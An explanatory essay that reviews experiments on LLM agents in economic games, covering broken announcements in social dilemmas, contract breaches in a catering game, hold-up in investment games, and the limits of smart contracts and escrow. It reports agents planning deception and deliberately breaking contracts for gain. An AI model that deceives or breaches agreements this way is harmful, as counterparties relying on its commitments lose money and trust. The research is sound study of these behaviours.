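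*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) connected GPT-4 agents to smart contracts on a blockchain simulated on one machine. The researchers wrote the contracts, which registered agents, assigned tasks and updated reputations. The agents did not negotiate the terms with each other.

In June 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two agents had negotiated, signed and executed a Ricardian contract, which joins legal prose to executable code (Unchained, *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*). Such contracts are meant to combine exact execution with language a court could interpret. But a single demonstration by the companies involved can't show how often agents would write code that matched the prose.

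To guarantee their deal on a blockchain, the two copies of GPT-4.1 would each have to lock up three chips before the first move. If they had signed the faulty draft, the contract would have held a red chip for a green square, and Blue would have needed Red's consent to change it.

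## What agents do when they can breach or renegotiate

In the CT-Bench games, a player who had signed a tile list could not withhold a promised chip, because software transferred it. Without such enforcement, an agent can say one thing and do another, and other experiments have measured how often this happens.

### Announcements that nobody enforces

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. There was no penalty for breaking an announcement, but the agents saw afterwards who had done it and rated each other's trustworthiness before the next round. The agents were prompted to maximise their own outcome.

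The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. When all five used the same model, they broke these shares of their announcements (each figure covers 1,000 announcements in 20 games):

| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out or staying home; the bar is fun only if under half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
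| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to catch; the lake collapses if the total is too high | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer; everyone loses if nobody does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | How many of five tokens to put in a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | How hard to work; the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Llama was by far the most reliable model in the fishing game and the least reliable in the bar game. An owner who tested an agent in one of these games would learn little about how it would behave in another.

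The rates at which agents broke their announcements also changed during a game. In the diner's dilemma, the Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. They had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish before ordering the expensive one. They were no more cooperative, since their average payoff stayed at about $2, the amount each diner gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. By the last round of the public goods game, GPT and Claude agents both kept more than 90 per cent of their announcements, but the payoffs imply that Claude agents contributed about two tokens each and GPT agents almost none.

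Many of the breaches were planned. In the diner's dilemma, GPT's private plan differed from its announcement in nearly every case, though in the volunteer's dilemma this was true of only 4.5 per cent of the announcements it broke. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

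### When a broken announcement hurts somebody

In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while the expensive one costs $8 and gives $10. If all five order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead. If one orders the expensive dish, everybody's share of the bill rises by $1.20, and that diner comes out $6.80 ahead while the others come out $1.80 ahead.

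The GPT agents told each other they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one and ended with $2 each. The Llama agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Each broken announcement saved the other diners money, and the Llama agents averaged $2.99.

A false announcement does more damage when somebody relies on it. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, everyone else gets $1 if at least one agent volunteers, and all lose $5 if nobody does. In the first round, Llama agents broke 98 per cent of their announcements and every agent lost $5. Nearly all of them must have announced that they would volunteer. Hearing the others offer would have given each of the five a good reason to stay out, and none volunteered.

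Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first averaged $0.82 when playing with four GPT agents, which averaged $2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. The researchers think this happens because Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments and the other models do not.

The researchers' explanation is plausible for GPT, whose agents were deceptive in 79 per cent of cases, but it fits Claude poorly. Judging by the payoffs, the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish practically every time. They were deceptive in only 14 per cent of cases, so they must usually have announced it honestly. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, and in its own groups it did so in almost every round, even though the other agents had announced the expensive one. Most of its loss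 to Claude therefore seems to come from its own choices rather than false announcements. The explanation also doesn't fit the result for two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents, where the Llama agents averaged $4.38, well above the GPT agents.

### Signing a contract and then breaking it

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then decide each week whether to keep it. The customer makes six payments, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food in the five weeks between payments. Either can do less than it promised. The customer cannot get a refund, and the two cannot communicate or renegotiate after signing.

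In tests, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, although about 15 per cent of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides. To measure how the models carried out contracts separately from their negotiating skill, the researchers then generated 180 contracts for them and paired each model with programs instead of another model. One program kept the contract for as long as the model did.

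All three models often broke contracts with this cooperative partner. As caterers, Claude broke the contract in 42 per cent of games, GPT in 29 per cent and Gemini in 16 per cent. The cooperative program fell short in 3 per cent when it played the caterer, because it could not always get the ingredients. As a customer, GPT broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Claude and Gemini did so less often as customers, complying in 94 and 92 per cent of payment weeks, compared with 83 per cent for GPT. (A customer who skips one payment in six complies in 83 per cent.)

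Breaking the contract was usually profitable. GPT customers ended with an average of $366 in food and unspent money, compared with $344 for the cooperative program in the same role. GPT and Claude caterers made about $55 and $54, compared with the program's $49. Gemini caterers made only $41, so they gained nothing overall from their breaches.

One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped. At the game's prices, for example, the last delivery might be one pizza, one pasta and one soup, which the customer values at $21 and has agreed to buy for $12. In a week of high prices, the ingredients cost $16, so the caterer would save $4 by not delivering. The customer would keep the $12 but miss food worth $21, losing $9, which is more than the caterer saves.

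### Whether the contracts were too hard to keep

A caterer can fail to fulfil a contract through bad luck, because prices vary, ingredients spoil and orders may arrive incomplete. The researchers therefore compared contracts that a caterer could expect to fulfil 55 per cent of the time with easier ones, where the figure was as high as 95 per cent. The models broke the easier contracts about as often as the harder ones. Clauses that let the caterer substitute dishes or make up a shortfall later did not reduce breaches either.

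This is good evidence that difficulty was not the main cause. It could hardly have been for customers, who only had to pay. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, done with the help of a language model, the researchers classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches and 56 per cent of caterers' breaches as deliberate. Accidents and misjudgements therefore still explain a good part of the caterers' breaches.

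The models were better at protecting themselves. When a second program never paid or never delivered, they nearly always stopped delivering or paying in response, but some were slow to stop. Claude models acting as caterers started with $20 or $40 and lost an average of $19.60 supplying a customer that paid nothing.

### Hold-up

An agent can exploit a partner without breaking a promise. If one side has to invest before the two agree on a price, the other can wait until the money is spent and then demand better terms, a risk economists call hold-up.

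Suppose a seller has a water treatment unit worth $10,000 to an aquarium. For $8,000, the seller can adapt the unit to fit the aquarium's tanks, which raises its value there to $22,000. Nobody else wants the unit in either form. Adapting it adds $12,000 of value for $8,000, so the two could share a gain of $4,000. But once the seller has spent the $8,000, the aquarium can offer $1,000 for the unit. The seller's only alternative is to sell nothing, so it accepts and loses $7,000. A seller that expects this offer will not adapt the unit.

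Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, used these numbers to test which contracts protect the investment. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so no contract can make the price depend on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played 1,440 games, 288 under each arrangement. The table compares them with people in a laboratory experiment by the economists Hoppe and Schmitz:

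| Contract | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | Sellers' investment: people | Sellers' investment: agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer offers a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the prompt mentions $15,000 as a common price that binds nobody | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The unit is sold for $15,000 automatically | 23.4% | 0% |
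| Option | The buyer may buy for $15,000; otherwise no sale can ever take place | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy for $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

Without a contract, the seller can expect $0 or $1,000 whether or not it adapts the unit. Mentioning a reference price doesn't change that. A fixed price guarantees the seller $15,000 either way, so it would keep the $8,000 and deliver the ordinary unit. The buyer would then pay $15,000 for something worth $10,000. Every buyer in the games foresaw this and refused to sign.

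The option works because the buyer's decision depends on the seller's. At a price of $15,000, the buyer gains $7,000 by buying an adapted unit but loses $5,000 by buying an ordinary one. The seller therefore makes a sale only if it adapts the unit, and earns $15,000 − $8,000 = $7,000.

If the buyer can renegotiate, this protection disappears. The buyer of an adapted unit gains $7,000 by using the option but $21,000 by letting it lapse and offering $1,000. No seller adapted under this contract, so no buyer faced this choice in the games. Yao and colleagues put it to buyers separately, telling them that the seller had adapted the unit. None used the option, and none offered more than $1,000.

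Human sellers invested much more often with a renegotiable option than with no contract, perhaps because people see the price in a contract as what each side is entitled to. The agents showed no sign of this. The comparison is loose, since the people played in a laboratory under somewhat different rules. The 288 games are also weaker evidence than 288 different problems would be, because they repeat one problem across 96 business settings, with only two sets of amounts, one triple the other.

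The agents might have been repeating the textbook lesson that options protect investment, so Yao and colleagues also changed the numbers. In one version, the option price was $10,000 and the ordinary unit was worth $14,000 to the buyer. The buyer would buy the ordinary unit even without adaptation, so adapting it would only add to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted the unit, which shows that the agents responded to the payoffs.

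Hold-up also disappears if the investor sets the price. In a separate test, the agents were buyers who could invest before dealing with a pricing program. Opus and Sol chose the most profitable investment in all 768 decisions, which meant investing nothing when the program set the price. When a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, set the price itself, it gave up an average of $89,000 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering the program far more than the lowest price it would have accepted.

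### How far the instructions explain this behaviour

All of these agents had instructions to pursue their own side's gain, which might explain their behaviour. Yao and colleagues tested this by deleting the sentence about maximising profit. In 576 games without it, every seller still adapted the unit under the plain option, and none did without a contract or under the renegotiable option. Buyers who learned that the seller had adapted the unit still offered no more than $1,000.

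The models evidently acted selfishly even without the instruction. But in the rest of the prompt, each agent still represented one company, every outcome was described as an amount of money, and the two sides would never deal with each other again, so the agents had little reason to be generous. The result might not hold for an agent with a broader task, such as keeping a good supplier.

A seller that declines to invest also breaks no promise, so this test can't explain the breaches in the catering games. In those games, the researchers kept the instruction to maximise profit but also told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner repeatedly. Breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. With both additions, customers earned about as much as the cooperative program would have, and caterers earned much less.

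The models mostly kept their contracts once somebody asked them to, so the original instructions explain a large part of the breaches. This gives the other party little assurance, because it normally can't read the prompt containing the rule against breaching, and whoever writes that prompt can profit by leaving the rule out. For an owner using GPT as a customer, the difference from the cooperative program was about $22 per contract.

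Instructions explain less of the agents' behaviour in the experiment with announcements. Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its outcome, yet the share of broken announcements ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the game and the model.

### What escrow would change

GPT customers gained by keeping the last payment after the last delivery. An escrow that collected this payment before the caterer delivered would remove the gain, provided the contract received reliable confirmation that the food had arrived. The escrow would need to hold only this payment, because the customer pays for the earlier deliveries along the way.

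Preventing the Claude caterer's breach would have required a bond rather than escrow, because the caterer had already decided to forgo the payment. In the example above, delivering costs the caterer $4 more than stopping, so a bond slightly above $4 would be enough if the contract always detected a missing delivery.

A larger bond could also compensate the customer, who loses $9 if the food doesn't come. If the caterer had to pay the customer that $9 for failing to deliver, it would deliver whenever the ingredients cost less than $21, which is what the food is worth to the customer. If the ingredients cost $25, the caterer would lose $13 by delivering, so it would pay the $9 instead. The customer would be equally well off either way, but delivering would waste $4 because the ingredients cost that much more than the food is worth.

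Bad luck makes it difficult to write a fair contract. In the most uncertain version of the game, up to half of an order of ingredients may fail to arrive, and only the caterer can see its stock and the prices it faces. The caterer could therefore invent a shortage if the contract excused them, but a contract that allowed no excuses would take the bond from a caterer that had done its best.

### Why code cannot rule out a new deal

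The plain option protected investment because the game's rules made a later sale impossible. Yao and colleagues recommend such options only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. A smart contract seems well suited to this, since whoever writes it can make its terms unchangeable.

But the buyer can leave the first contract unchanged, let the option lapse, and offer $1,000 through a second contract or by bank transfer. At that point both sides gain from the new deal, the buyer by $21,000 and the seller by $1,000. The original code would have run as written, and the seller would still have lost most of its investment.

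Putting the price in escrow doesn't solve the problem. A contract that pays the seller $15,000 for delivering any unit is the same as the fixed-price contract, under which no seller adapted. If an evaluator could confirm the adaptation, the contract could pay for it directly, and the parties would not need an option. But hold-up arises in this game because no outsider can verify the adaptation.

The parties might instead charge the buyer a fee for letting the option lapse. Let *v* be the unit's value to the buyer and *b* the fee, both in thousands of dollars. The buyer gains *v* − 15 by using the option and *v* − 1 − *b* by letting it lapse and paying 1 for the unit. It uses the option when

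*v* − 15 > *v* − 1 − *b*, or *b* > 14.

The unit's value cancels out, so the buyer's choice no longer depends on whether the seller adapted the unit. If the fee is below $14,000, the buyer always renegotiates and the seller gets $1,000 either way. If the fee is higher, the buyer always pays $15,000, even for an ordinary unit. The seller gains nothing by adapting in either case.

A penalty of more than $14,000 for buying the unit outside the contract would work, as long as the buyer could still let the option lapse and leave without paying. The buyer would then use the option for an adapted unit and decline an ordinary one. But the code would have to detect a sale that both parties want to hide and could settle from other wallets or in cash. If the penalty went to the seller, the seller could also agree to return it as part of the new deal.

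Code could enforce the option if the item existed only on the blockchain. The seller could place a token in a contract that releases it for $15,000 before a deadline and otherwise locks it up permanently. If no administrator key could release the token, the two sides would have nothing left to renegotiate. A seller can't lock up a water treatment unit this way, or a market report, since it can keep a copy of the report.
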